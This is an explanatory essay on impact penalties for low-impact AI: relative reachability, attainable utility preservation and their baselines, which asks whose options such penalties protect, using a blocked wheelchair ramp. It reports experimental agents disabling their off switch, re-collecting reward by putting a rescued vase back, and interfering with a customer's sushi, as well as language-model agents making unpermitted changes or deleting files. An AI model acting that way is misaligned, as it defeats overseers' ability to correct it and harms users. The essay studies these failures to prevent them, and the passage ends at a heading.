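# Preserving human capabilities as the target of low-impact AI

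## Side effects, impact penalties and the question of whose options to protect

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change an AI system causes that its task did not require and its designers did not want. A low-impact AI does its task while causing as few side effects as it can. The usual proposal for building one is an impact penalty, which reduces the system's reward in proportion to how far its action changes some chosen quantity. Most proposed penalties are meant to keep options open, so the system loses reward when it closes off things that could otherwise still have happened. But a robot, its owner and a passer-by have different options in the same street, and one action can leave the robot's options intact while removing the passer-by's. The choice of which quantity to protect, called the penalty's target, therefore determines whose lost options reduce the system's reward.

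### The side-effects problem

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with two examples. In the first, a robot has to get from one point to another as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the second, a robot has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, but the first robot could avoid the damage by walking round the vase and losing a little time. A good rule would stop it from breaking the vase and still let the second robot break the eggs, without anyone having to write "vase" or "egg" into the rule.

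That last condition is the hard one. A designer who has thought of the vase can deduct reward for breaking it. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such side effect in advance. A reward function that covers only the task gives everything else zero weight, so the robot will cause major damage elsewhere if doing so brings a tiny gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be bad on average, since the existing state of a place may already reflect what people want, and side effects tend to disturb it.

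The problem now occurs in ordinary office software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 routine jobs in email, calendars and ticket systems, and checked every change they made against a list of what the user had permitted. In 15.2% of runs, the model made a change outside the list. Cancelling a whole series of meetings when the user had asked to cancel one would count. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8%, but that figure includes deliberately ambiguous requests, where any change made before asking for clarification counted as a violation. On the unambiguous jobs, 4.1% of successful runs went beyond what the user had permitted, which is probably the better measure of side effects in the vase sense. The study did not assess how much harm the violations did.

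Some of the harm is plain enough elsewhere. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 reported incidents and exploits in which AI agents damaged or leaked files. Overwriting and other writes made up 44% of them and deletion 39%, and 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. (These are shares of a collection of complaints, so they give no idea of how often such things happen.)

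A list of permitted changes can work for email, because the software records every change. It works much less well for a robot in a house or on a street, where almost any movement alters something, so researchers have looked for a general penalty on side effects.

### States, actions, policies and rewards

The vocabulary of impact penalties comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system, called the agent, learns from experience which behaviour earns the most reward. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where a robot is and whether a vase is whole. Each action the agent takes leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance, and the reward function then assigns a number, the reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

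Agents usually count later rewards for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 that comes two steps later than it might have is worth 0.81. The value of a state under a policy π is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows π:

V^π(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here E means the average over any randomness, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards after the first, second and third actions. An optimal policy gives every state the highest value it can have. Many impact penalties also need a no-op, an action that amounts to doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give it the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

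### The penalty and its three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues write the total reward at time t as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

The first term is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. The second is a penalty based on d, which measures how far the next state, sₜ₊₁, deviates from a baseline state, s′ₜ₊₁, in whatever respect the designers have chosen to protect. The number β sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of deviation.

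A flat prohibition would be simpler than a penalty but too strict. An agent that must never make its starting state unreachable can never make an omelette, even when someone wants one. A penalty allows the change if the reward is large enough. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each carry a penalty of 0.3. Going round the vase would reduce the first robot's task reward by 0.05, so it goes round. The omelette is worth 1, so the second robot breaks the eggs. However, the formula separates wanted from unwanted effects only through these sums. If going round the vase slowed the first robot enough to lose it more than 0.3 in task reward, it would break the vase.

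Three baselines are in common use. The starting-state baseline is the state the world was in when the agent began. It works if only the agent changes the world. Otherwise, it also penalizes the agent for changes that people or natural processes make, which gives the agent a reason to prevent them. In a toy sushi restaurant that Krakovna and colleagues built, some agents with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it.

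The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in by now had the agent done nothing from the beginning. Using this baseline removes the agent's reason to meddle with the sushi but creates an odd new incentive. For example, an agent might earn a reward for lifting a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction. Because the vase would have broken had the agent done nothing, the agent is penalized for as long as the vase survives. It therefore scores best by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

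*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state that would have followed if the agent had kept all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of its latest one. The agent is penalized for each action only once, so it gains nothing by undoing the rescue. Some effects are delayed, as when a vase placed on a conveyor belt breaks several steps later, so designers have to simulate both acting and doing nothing in a model of the world and compare the results. Even then, inaction can be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilt it anyway.

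Turner and colleagues connect each baseline with an assumption about what makes the world fit for the designers' real purposes. The starting-state baseline suits a world that was already in order when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline suits one that other processes would have put in order without the agent. Stepwise inaction suits one in which other processes, including people, keep readjusting to what the agent does. The baseline need not be a good state of affairs. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that work on side effects uses it as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard of performance. Choosing a baseline also doesn't settle what d should measure.

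### Early proposals

The penalty formula goes back to *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017; dated 2015), which gave the AI the utility function U = u − μR, where u is the task utility, R is the impact and μ is the weight on impact. They wanted u to have an upper limit that the AI could nearly reach easily, so that no gain on the task could outweigh the penalty for a huge impact. They measured impact against a world in which the AI was never successfully turned on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagined sending the start signal through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it.

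For R they suggested, among other things, comparing the two worlds on millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Few of these variables need to matter to anyone. The researchers hoped that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. Another version in the same paper is closer to the present question. It uses a large set of utility functions, meant to include nearly everything people may really care about, and checks whether turning the AI on would change the expected value of any of them by much.

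Amodei and colleagues discussed the penalty in 2016 under the name "impact regularizer". They considered penalizing distance from the starting state, rejected that as naive, and moved on to comparison with a passive policy. They also remarked that avoiding side effects is only a stand-in for avoiding harm to others: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." The idea that the penalty is really meant to protect other people's interests was therefore present early. Later work mostly turned to quantities that an agent can calculate from its own model of the world, without modeling anyone else. *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field by Naiff and Goel (2023), describes low impact as the "do nothing else" part of a task, a phrase that also doesn't specify whose interests the AI should protect.

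### Whose options, and which ones

The two best-known penalties of this kind are both based on what the agent could do. Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, penalises an agent for making states harder for it to reach. Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, penalises changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals.

There is a reasonable argument for protecting the agent's own abilities. Turner and colleagues treat reward specification as a game of several rounds in which designers write a reward function, watch what happens and correct it. If a factory robot has broken expensive equipment in the meantime, the correction comes too late. A robot that stays able to pursue many different goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one, even though nobody has specified it yet. The argument seems sound for people who will later get what they want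 through the robot. It is weaker for a bystander, who will never give the robot an instruction and whose goals don't depend on what it can do.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Be Considerate* that earlier methods consider only how an agent's actions affect its own future abilities, while an effect that is good for one agent may be bad for another. In one of their examples, a workshop robot takes a tool from the shed and carries it for a whole shift, long after it has finished using it. The robot loses nothing and may even be able to do more with the tool in hand, but others who need the tool have to wait. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a robot chef in a student kitchen, which should not finish the milk if somebody else may want some.

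More recently, Heitzig and Potham (2026) made the same objection in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, writing that reachability and attainable utility measure what an agent forecloses from its own perspective, not human capability. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) similarly describes attainable utility preservation as protecting futures that are the agent's own options. This focus on the agent's options does no harm in many simple cases, because the robot and the people near it lose the same things. If the robot smashes a vase, for example, neither it nor they can use the vase again. Problems arise when their abilities differ, such as when a robot can lift a load that a person cannot, or a person needs a slope that the robot does not.

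An impact penalty has to specify which options count, as well as whose. When someone moves a pile of bricks a few inches to the left, the exact former arrangement is gone until somebody restores it, but no one minds. The penalty therefore needs a way to distinguish trivial options from important ones, or a reason for treating them alike.

The candidates differ on both points. Reachable states are the situations an agent could still bring about. Attainable utility is the reward it could still collect if it pursued other goals. Primary goods, a concept from the political philosopher John Rawls, are all-purpose means such as rights, opportunities and income. Capabilities are people's real opportunities to do and be things they have reason to value, such as being in good health. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* credits the economist Amartya Sen with the idea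 and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum with its most influential theory of justice. Empowerment, a measure from information theory, is how much someone's actions can influence later states. Heitzig and Potham propose human power, meaning people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, with extra weight for those who have little of it.

### The blocked ramp

Delivery robots already get in the way of people who need curb ramps. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, wrote in CityLab (2019) that a robot sat motionless on the curb ramp as she was crossing a four-lane street. The traffic light turned green while she was still in the road, and she had to force her chair up the curb beside the ramp. According to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*, the university paused its tests of the robots and resumed them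 after Starship, the company that runs them, had adjusted its software. Fixing side effects one at a time in this way leaves other obstructions possible. ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) reported that a runner had filmed several delivery robots blocking a sidewalk.

A simplified example helps compare the targets. A robot has to clear building materials from a gate, where they are currently in nobody's way. It can move them to a ramp for a task reward of 1.0, or to a shed for 0.9. The robot can undo either move in one step, but will do so only if its task requires it.

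Two people live in the building that the ramp serves. Ana walks and can come and go whether or not the ramp is clear. Ben uses a wheelchair and needs the ramp to leave home. He goes to four places: a clinic, a library, a workplace and a park. He cannot move the materials himself.

With no penalty, the robot chooses the ramp, because 1.0 is more than 0.9. The penalty is β times the deviation, and it changes the robot's choice only if it is more than 0.1 higher for the ramp than for the shed. For this first move, all three baselines are the same state, with the materials still at the gate, so the choice of baseline cannot explain any disagreement between the measures about where the robot should put them.

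## Protecting the states that can be reached

One candidate for d is a measure of how many situations the AI could still bring about. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, built an impact penalty on this idea, and in 2019 they revised the paper under its present title, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They start from a number for how easily an agent can get from one state, x, to another, y:

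R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps that policy π takes to reach y, and the maximum means that the agent uses whichever policy gives y the highest reachability. With γ = 0.99, the state the agent is already in has a reachability of 1, a state one step away has 0.99, a state ten steps away has about 0.90, and a state it can never reach has 0. Chance also lowers reachability. If a step leads to y half the time and otherwise makes y unreachable, the reachability of y is 0.495. Setting γ to 1 removes the penalty for delay, so reachability becomes the highest probability of ever reaching y.

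### From unreachability to relative reachability

The obvious penalty is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state, which Krakovna and colleagues call unreachability. The penalty is 0 if the agent is still in the baseline state and reaches its maximum of 1 if the agent can never get back to it. Breaking a single vase makes the baseline permanently unreachable, so breaking ninety-nine more adds no penalty. This matters most when the task itself requires something irreversible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues note in a follow-up paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), that a penalty of this type is the same for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire.

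Relative reachability looks at every state instead of one:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Here sₜ is the current state, s′ₜ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all |S| states s. For each state s, the agent compares how reachable s is from the current state with how reachable it would be from the baseline. A drop in reachability counts in full, and a gain counts as zero.

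Krakovna and colleagues describe a case with two vases and four possible states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. From the state with both whole, the agent can reach all four. Once it breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach "both whole" or "only the second broken", so with γ = 1 the penalty is 2/4. Breaking the second vase as well makes "only the first broken" unreachable and raises the penalty to 3/4. Under the unreachability measure, the penalty would be 1 both times.

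The relative reachability penalty does grow with the damage, which corrects the fault for the second vase, but it levels off so quickly that it hardly does so for the fiftieth. Each additional broken vase halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so the first adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. In a room of a hundred vases, the first ten bring the penalty to just over 0.999, and the other ninety together add less than 0.001.

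Counting only drops stops gains from cancelling losses. Otherwise, an agent could take someone's sushi, put a vase in its place and incur no penalty, a weakness Krakovna and colleagues find in penalties on lost empowerment. But the post *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* describes a test in which versions of the agent that counted only drops disabled their own off switch, while versions that counted changes in both directions did not. Counting both directions, though, makes it harder for the agent to bring about changes that people want.

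### The sushi, vase and box experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalties in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of square cells. Their agents were tabular, meaning each kept a table with a separate value for every action in every state. For the 2019 revision, they ran each agent with 20 random seeds and tried a range of values for β.

In the sushi restaurant gridworld, taking the customer's dish off the belt is interference, because the agent prevents something that it did not cause and that is irrelevant to its task. In another gridworld, the agent rescues a vase from a belt, and putting the vase back to match the baseline is offsetting. In the box world, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, while a slightly longer route pushes it somewhere the agent can move it again. On either route, the agent ends up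 on the far side of the box and can't restore the exact starting state.

The discounted penalties led to this behaviour:

| Penalty | Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Starting state | Leaves the dish | Keeps the vase safe | Corners the box |
| Unreachability | Inaction | Leaves the dish | Puts the vase back | Corners the box |
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish | Keeps the vase safe | Corners the box |
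| Relative reachability | Starting state | Takes the dish | Keeps the vase safe | Keeps the box movable |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Leaves the dish | Puts the vase back | Keeps the box movable |
| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish | Keeps the vase safe | Keeps the box movable |

The choice of baseline explains the failures with the sushi and the vase, but unreachability fails in the box world with every baseline. One success in the table is accidental. With the starting-state baseline, an agent penalised for unreachability leaves the sushi alone only because the belt has already made the starting state unreachable, so the penalty is at its maximum whatever the agent does. Victoria Krakovna, the lead researcher, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that this was an artefact of the gridworld.

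Offsetting also depends on the discount. With γ = 1, rescuing the vase incurs no penalty, because the agent could always put it back and let it break, so the agent has nothing to offset. This is why relative reachability with the plain inaction baseline passed all three tests in the 2018 version, which used no discount in its gridworlds. In that version's box world, the agent got 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 per move. The relative reachability agent reached the best possible safety score, 43, for values of β from 0.05 to 2, while agents that cornered the box scored 35. A simpler penalty, based on how far the agent and the box had moved, failed at every β because pushing the box into the corner moved it as far as pushing it to the safe side.

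These small worlds were designed to distinguish the penalties, so they are good evidence about incentives but not about how often a real robot would go wrong. Krakovna told AXRP that in an early vase world, the agent kept taking the vase off the belt and putting it back to collect the reward again, until the layout was changed so that it couldn't reach the vase after putting it back.

### Second thoughts about the baseline

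The table makes stepwise inaction look like the best baseline. Krakovna and colleagues at first drew that conclusion, but withdrew it in their 2020 paper because of an example in which an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent loses reward for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. From then on the open door is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. Under the plain inaction baseline, the door was never opened and the vase is whole, so the agent has a reason to close the door behind it.

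Some offsetting is therefore what people want. The 2020 paper recommends the inaction baseline, and Krakovna suggested on AXRP that the task reward should prevent harmful offsetting, for instance by rewarding the agent for every moment the vase is whole instead of once for rescuing it. This leaves more work to the designer, and Krakovna was not satisfied with any existing baseline. A world in which the agent never acted also becomes a less relevant comparison as the agent runs for years.

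The same paper gives relative reachability a rationale it had lacked, which is that side effects matter because someone may later want the agent to do another task in the same place. Krakovna and colleagues model the later task as reaching one particular state, with every state equally likely to be the goal, and reward the agent for being able to reach it quickly. That reward alone would make the agent guard the sushi, so they add an imaginary reference agent that starts from the baseline state, and they give the real agent credit only once both have reached the goal.

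If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent n′, the credit is γ to the power of whichever number is larger. Compared with a real agent that is at least as fast as the reference agent, the loss is

max(0, γ^n′ − γ^n)

which is the drop that relative reachability counts for that state. The match is exact only in worlds without chance. It gives the equal weighting a meaning: any state is as likely as any other to be what somebody next asks the agent to bring about.

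### Larger worlds and language-model agents

The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical because it needs the reachability of every state from every other. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, point out that the computation grows with the square of the number of states, so a thousand states make a million pairs. In the 2020 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, agents collected coins in a maze where they could get boxes permanently stuck. The exact method avoided all side effects with two boxes but ran out of memory with three. A neural network that estimated reachability from samples could be used with three boxes, but it still left 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 without a penalty. Turner and colleagues had more success at larger scale by protecting attainable utility instead, in a game with billions of states.

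Another difficulty is that an agent in a large world almost never returns to exactly the same state. Krakovna and colleagues therefore define a version that gives partial credit for getting close. A state at distance δ from the target counts as e^(−δ), so an exact match counts as 1 and a distant state as almost nothing. This handles the pile of bricks that someone has moved a few inches, provided someone chooses a distance measure that treats a few inches as minor and a blocked doorway as significant.

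Recent work on language-model agents that use software tools mostly rates actions one at a time. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, label every tool by its effect and require the user's confirmation before any action the agent cannot undo, such as sending an email, which the recipients will have read. *POLAR* (2026) searches for a sequence of calls that would undo an action and scores what the sequence would fail to recover. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort 536 tools into five classes of reversibility and put 115 of them in the most severe one. Their labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with the help of an AI, only 75 of the ratings matched.

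Rating single actions takes far less computation than averaging over states, but it is closer to unreachability than to relative reachability because it measures whether the earlier state can be restored. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat severity separately. They are also unusually explicit about who does the undoing. An action counts as fully restorable only if the acting party already has the authority to reverse it without anyone else's help and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. In their file tests, however, restoring a saved copy brought back the original file but also erased edits that someone else had made in the meantime.

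### The ramp example

The robot at the gate can undo its move without anyone's help. Suppose that the position of the materials is all that the state records, so that there are three states, and that the robot can carry the materials from any position to any other in one step. With γ = 0.99, the reachabilities are:

| State to reach | From the gate (baseline) | From the ramp | From the shed |
|---|---|---|---|
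| Materials at the gate | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Materials on the ramp | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Materials in the shed | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |

Moving the materials to the ramp lowers the reachability of one state, the gate, by 0.01, an average drop of about 0.0033 over three states. Moving them to the shed gives the same average drop for the same reason. The robot's total is 1.0 − 0.0033β for the ramp and 0.9 − 0.0033β for the shed, so the ramp scores 0.1 higher at every β. Once β passes 300, the penalty for the ramp exceeds the task reward and the robot does nothing.

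Krakovna told AXRP that her rule of thumb for choosing β is to start high and lower it until the agent begins to act. Here, lowering β takes the robot straight from doing nothing to blocking Ben's way out. Unreachability does no better. It gives both moves a penalty of 0.01, and with γ = 1 both penalties are zero.

Changing only what the robot can undo can change its choice, even though nothing changes for Ben. Suppose the materials would set hard on the ramp, so that the robot could never move them again. The penalty for using the ramp is then about 0.66, and the robot chooses the shed for any β between roughly 0.15 and 270. Above 270 it does nothing. Now suppose the materials would not set, but the shed door would lock permanently behind them. The penalty for using the shed is then 0.66, which pushes the robot towards the ramp. In both versions, a blocked ramp keeps Ben at home.

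The formula measures which states the robot can reach, and Heitzig and Potham object to such measures in general for this reason. This reachability is also hypothetical. The maximum over policies includes a policy in which the robot clears the ramp in one step, even though nothing in its task will make it do so. A future user who can tell the robot to clear the ramp really has that option, but Ben doesn't, because he can't give it orders.

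### Weighting the states

The other weakness is that all states count alike. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people often value the reachability of some states much more than others, and suggest multiplying each state's drop by a weight, which an AI could learn from human feedback. This is a sensible repair, and it concedes a good deal. Much of the appeal of a general impact penalty was that designers would not have to specify what people care about. By 2021 Krakovna thought that an impact measure probably could not be both useful and independent of human values, though a separate, readable term for side effects might still be easier to inspect than one learned reward function for everything. (Economists have been through a similar argument about whether counting options can measure freedom.)

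In the ramp example, weights don't help. Both moves make only one state harder to reach, the one with the materials at the gate, so the two penalties stay equal whatever weight that state has. Even giving zero weight to having the materials on the ramp would change nothing.

Krakovna's other suggestion on AXRP goes further because it changes what counts as a state. The description of the world should be as coarse as possible while still recording every difference that people care about. If the robot's states included Ben's whereabouts, and its model predicted that Ben goes out when the ramp is clear, then blocking the ramp would delay every state in which Ben is at the clinic or the library. The penalty would then be larger for the ramp than for the shed, and for some values of β the robot would choose the shed. But the extra penalty would come from the step the robot needs to clear the ramp,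 not from Ben's inability to clear it, so a robot that could clear the ramp faster would lose less reward for leaving it blocked.

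## Protecting what the AI itself could still achieve

Relative reachability treats every state as one the agent might later need to reach. But people often want something other than a state reached once, such as a floor that stays clean or as many widgets as possible by evening. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner and colleagues proposed in *Conservative Agency*, therefore considers goals instead of states. The agent loses reward when an action changes how well it could achieve goals it is not currently pursuing.

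### How the penalty works

The designer first picks a set of auxiliary reward functions, R₁, R₂ and so on. One of them might give a reward of 1 for every step on which a certain vase is whole. For each function Rᵢ, the agent learns Q-values. The Q-value Qᵢ(s, a), or attainable utility, is the most reward the agent could collect under Rᵢ if it took action a in state s and then acted optimally for Rᵢ.

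The agent compares each action with the no-op, written ∅, and adds up the differences over all the auxiliary goals, ignoring their signs:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

This sum depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If a designer multiplied every auxiliary reward by ten, the goals would be the same but the penalty would be ten times as large. Turner and colleagues therefore divide it by the total the agent could attain after doing nothing:

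Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The agent then maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the task reward and λ has the same job as β in the earlier formula. Turner and colleagues read λ, loosely, as how strongly the designers suspect that they have got the task reward wrong. The baseline is stepwise inaction, so doing nothing never costs the agent anything. Relative reachability is a special case, in which each auxiliary goal is to reach one particular state and only losses count.

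### Why arbitrary goals might protect the right one

The designers don't know the correct reward function, but Turner and colleagues are betting that they can still protect the agent's ability to optimize it, because an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. Spilt paint hinders every goal that requires a clean factory floor, and a broken machine hinders every goal that depends on what it makes. Such damage probably also affects goals that nobody has written down, so an arbitrary sample of goals can stand in for the right one even if the sample doesn't include it.

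This is an empirical claim. If the AI's ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to its ability to achieve others, a random sample of goals would protect the vase only if it included one much like "don't break the vase", and designers would need an enormous sample to get one. Turner and colleagues used goals that gave each state a random reward between 0 and 1. They used 30 of these goals by default, but found that five were enough.

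### Gains and the off switch

Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for becoming more capable as well as less, because designers can only correct an agent that lets them switch it off. Suppose the agent predicts that somebody will shut it down if it does nothing. Once off, it can collect no reward under any goal, so doing nothing has a very low Q-value for every goal, and disabling the switch has a higher one. Disabling the switch therefore incurs a large penalty if changes in either direction count, but none if only losses do.

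Even then, the penalty can miss a shutdown that comes slightly later. Suppose the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, and its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step it stays on. With γ = 0.996, the value used in the experiments, disabling the switch now has a Q-value of 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing now has a Q-value of 249, because Q-values are defined for an agent that does what is best for the goal from the next step on, which here means disabling the switch then. The measured change is 1, whereas comparing with actually being off would give 250.

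The remedy is to simulate further ahead. The agent uses a model of the world to predict what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing for several steps, and compares that with doing nothing throughout. It is still on at the end of the first simulation but has been shut down by the end of the second, so the penalty is large again. This works only if the model can predict the shutdown.

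### The gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. In each, the agent could earn 1 for its task. If it caused a particular side effect, the researchers deducted 2 from its score, but the agent did not observe this penalty. In Options, the agent can irreversibly push a crate into a corner. In Damage, it can bump into a person pacing back and forth. In Correction, it can disable its off switch. Offset is the test with the rescued vase, and in Interference, the agent should not stop a pallet on its way to a person. The researchers also changed one design choice at a time to find out which mattered.

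| Agent | How it differs from full AUP | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| AUP | – | None |
| Standard | Has no penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |
| Model-free AUP | Does not simulate further ahead | Correction |
| Decrease AUP | Counts only losses | Correction |
| Starting-state AUP | Uses the starting-state baseline | Correction, Interference |
| Inaction AUP | Uses the plain inaction baseline | Offset |
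| Relative reachability | Protects reachable states, counts only losses, uses the plain inaction baseline | Correction, Offset |

The last row looks like a win for attainable utility over reachable states, but I doubt that it is one.

Relative reachability failed exactly the tests that AUP failed when it counted only losses or used the plain inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their design choices. The results are good evidence about baselines and counting gains, but not much evidence about which target is better.

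Damage is the only test in which the agent can hurt somebody. If the agent touches the person, the person disappears from the grid. The AUP agent goes around the person because random goals give different rewards to states with and without the person, so removing the person changes what the agent can attain. It would go around a moving crate for the same reason. The calculation does not include what the person could do or wanted to do.

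λ must also be chosen carefully, because an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could attain nothing under any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equalled the scale, leaving a net reward of 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1. The default was 0.67.

### SafeLife

Those gridworlds had a few dozen states each. In 2020, Turner and colleagues moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns reward for creating or removing cells of certain colours, and can destroy fragile green patterns along the way. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

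Random rewards for billions of states would be far too hard to learn from, so the researchers used a single auxiliary reward that the system generated itself. The agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number. This number became the auxiliary reward, though nobody had chosen it for its meaning. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for this reward, then trained on the penalised task reward. The table compares the results with those of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained without a penalty.

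| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Task reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while new yellow cells keep appearing | 39% | 111% |

A cruder method penalized every cell that differed from its starting value. It reduced side effects more than AUP did in the second and third tasks, where little changed unless the agent changed it. But the agent also earned less reward, and in the fourth task it usually earned none. With AUP, side effects tended to increase when the agent trained on more levels, although they stayed below PPO's, and with a high enough λ the agent stopped moving.

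Surprisingly, one meaningless goal was enough. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes an agent less able to achieve a wide range of goals, as their bet requires. But these goals all belong to the same agent. The researchers write that they neither assume nor model the presence of another agent, and SafeLife contains nobody else whose options the agent could remove.

### Future tasks

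The future-tasks method of Krakovna and colleagues, which supplied the rationale for relative reachability, uses a bonus instead of a penalty. In its basic form, the agent receives

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

Vᵢ(s) is higher the sooner the agent could complete future task i from state s, and F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. D(s) is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that, because 1 − γ is the assumed chance that the task ends at each step. Each future task is in effect an auxiliary reward function that gives a reward of 1 for reaching one state. The researchers set β as high as they could without stopping the agent from completing its current task.

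Krakovna and colleagues also defined interference formally. The bonus gives the agent an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed, the agent could earn more by departing from a default course, such as doing nothing. The basic bonus creates this incentive in the sushi restaurant, where the agent took the dish in every episode. Adding the imaginary reference agent described earlier reduced the rate to zero. In versions that used a neural network to estimate the bonus, the rate fell from 0.64 per episode to 0.05. They also proved that the reference agent removes the incentive in deterministic environments.

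F could reflect people's wishes if the agent learned the probabilities from human feedback, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest. The agent would then protect its ability to do what people are likely to ask of it, but it would still have no reason to protect people's ability to do things without its help.

### Use in 2026

According to Kovalenko and Redchych, researchers studying language-model agents have mostly looked for unrequested changes when evaluating a finished system, not when training it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep AUP's sum of absolute differences from a default action but replace the Q-values with scores from separate overseers, such as smaller language models, so the penalty no longer has to measure what the agent could achieve. They also adjust λ while the system runs. They give three reasons for changing AUP: it needs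 optimal Q-values for every auxiliary goal, it offers no principled way to choose λ, and it provides no guarantee about how often violations occur.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* changes the target to harm done to the recipient of the AI's actions. It first limits that harm, and the AI then uses its own objective to choose among the remaining actions. Because the limit is strict, a large task reward cannot outweigh the harm, as it could if harm were only penalized.

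### The ramp under attainable utility

Give the robot at the gate one auxiliary goal for each position of the materials. Each goal pays 1 for every step that ends with the materials in that position. With γ = 0.99, the Q-values are:

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Move to the ramp | Move to the shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials at the gate | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Materials on the ramp | 99 | 100 | 99 |
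| Materials in the shed | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Total | 298 | 298 | 298 |

A goal is worth 100 if the materials are in the right place after the action, and 99 if the robot needs one more step. Using the ramp lowers one Q-value by 1 and raises another by 1, so the penalty is 2. Dividing by the scale of 298 gives about 0.0067, and the shed has the same scaled penalty. The robot's total is 1.0 − 0.0067λ for the ramp and 0.9 − 0.0067λ for the shed, so the robot blocks the ramp at every λ up to 149 and does nothing above that.

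If the materials had started on the ramp, moving them to the gate would have let Ben out, but the robot would still have received a penalty of 0.0067, the same as for shutting him in.

A designer could add a fourth auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the ramp clear. The scaled penalty would then be 3/398 for the ramp and 2/398 for the shed, and the robot would choose the shed for any λ between about 40 and 179. But a designer who thinks of the ramp could simply include keeping it clear in the task reward, and AUP was attractive because designers would not have to do that.

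### From the AI's power to people's options

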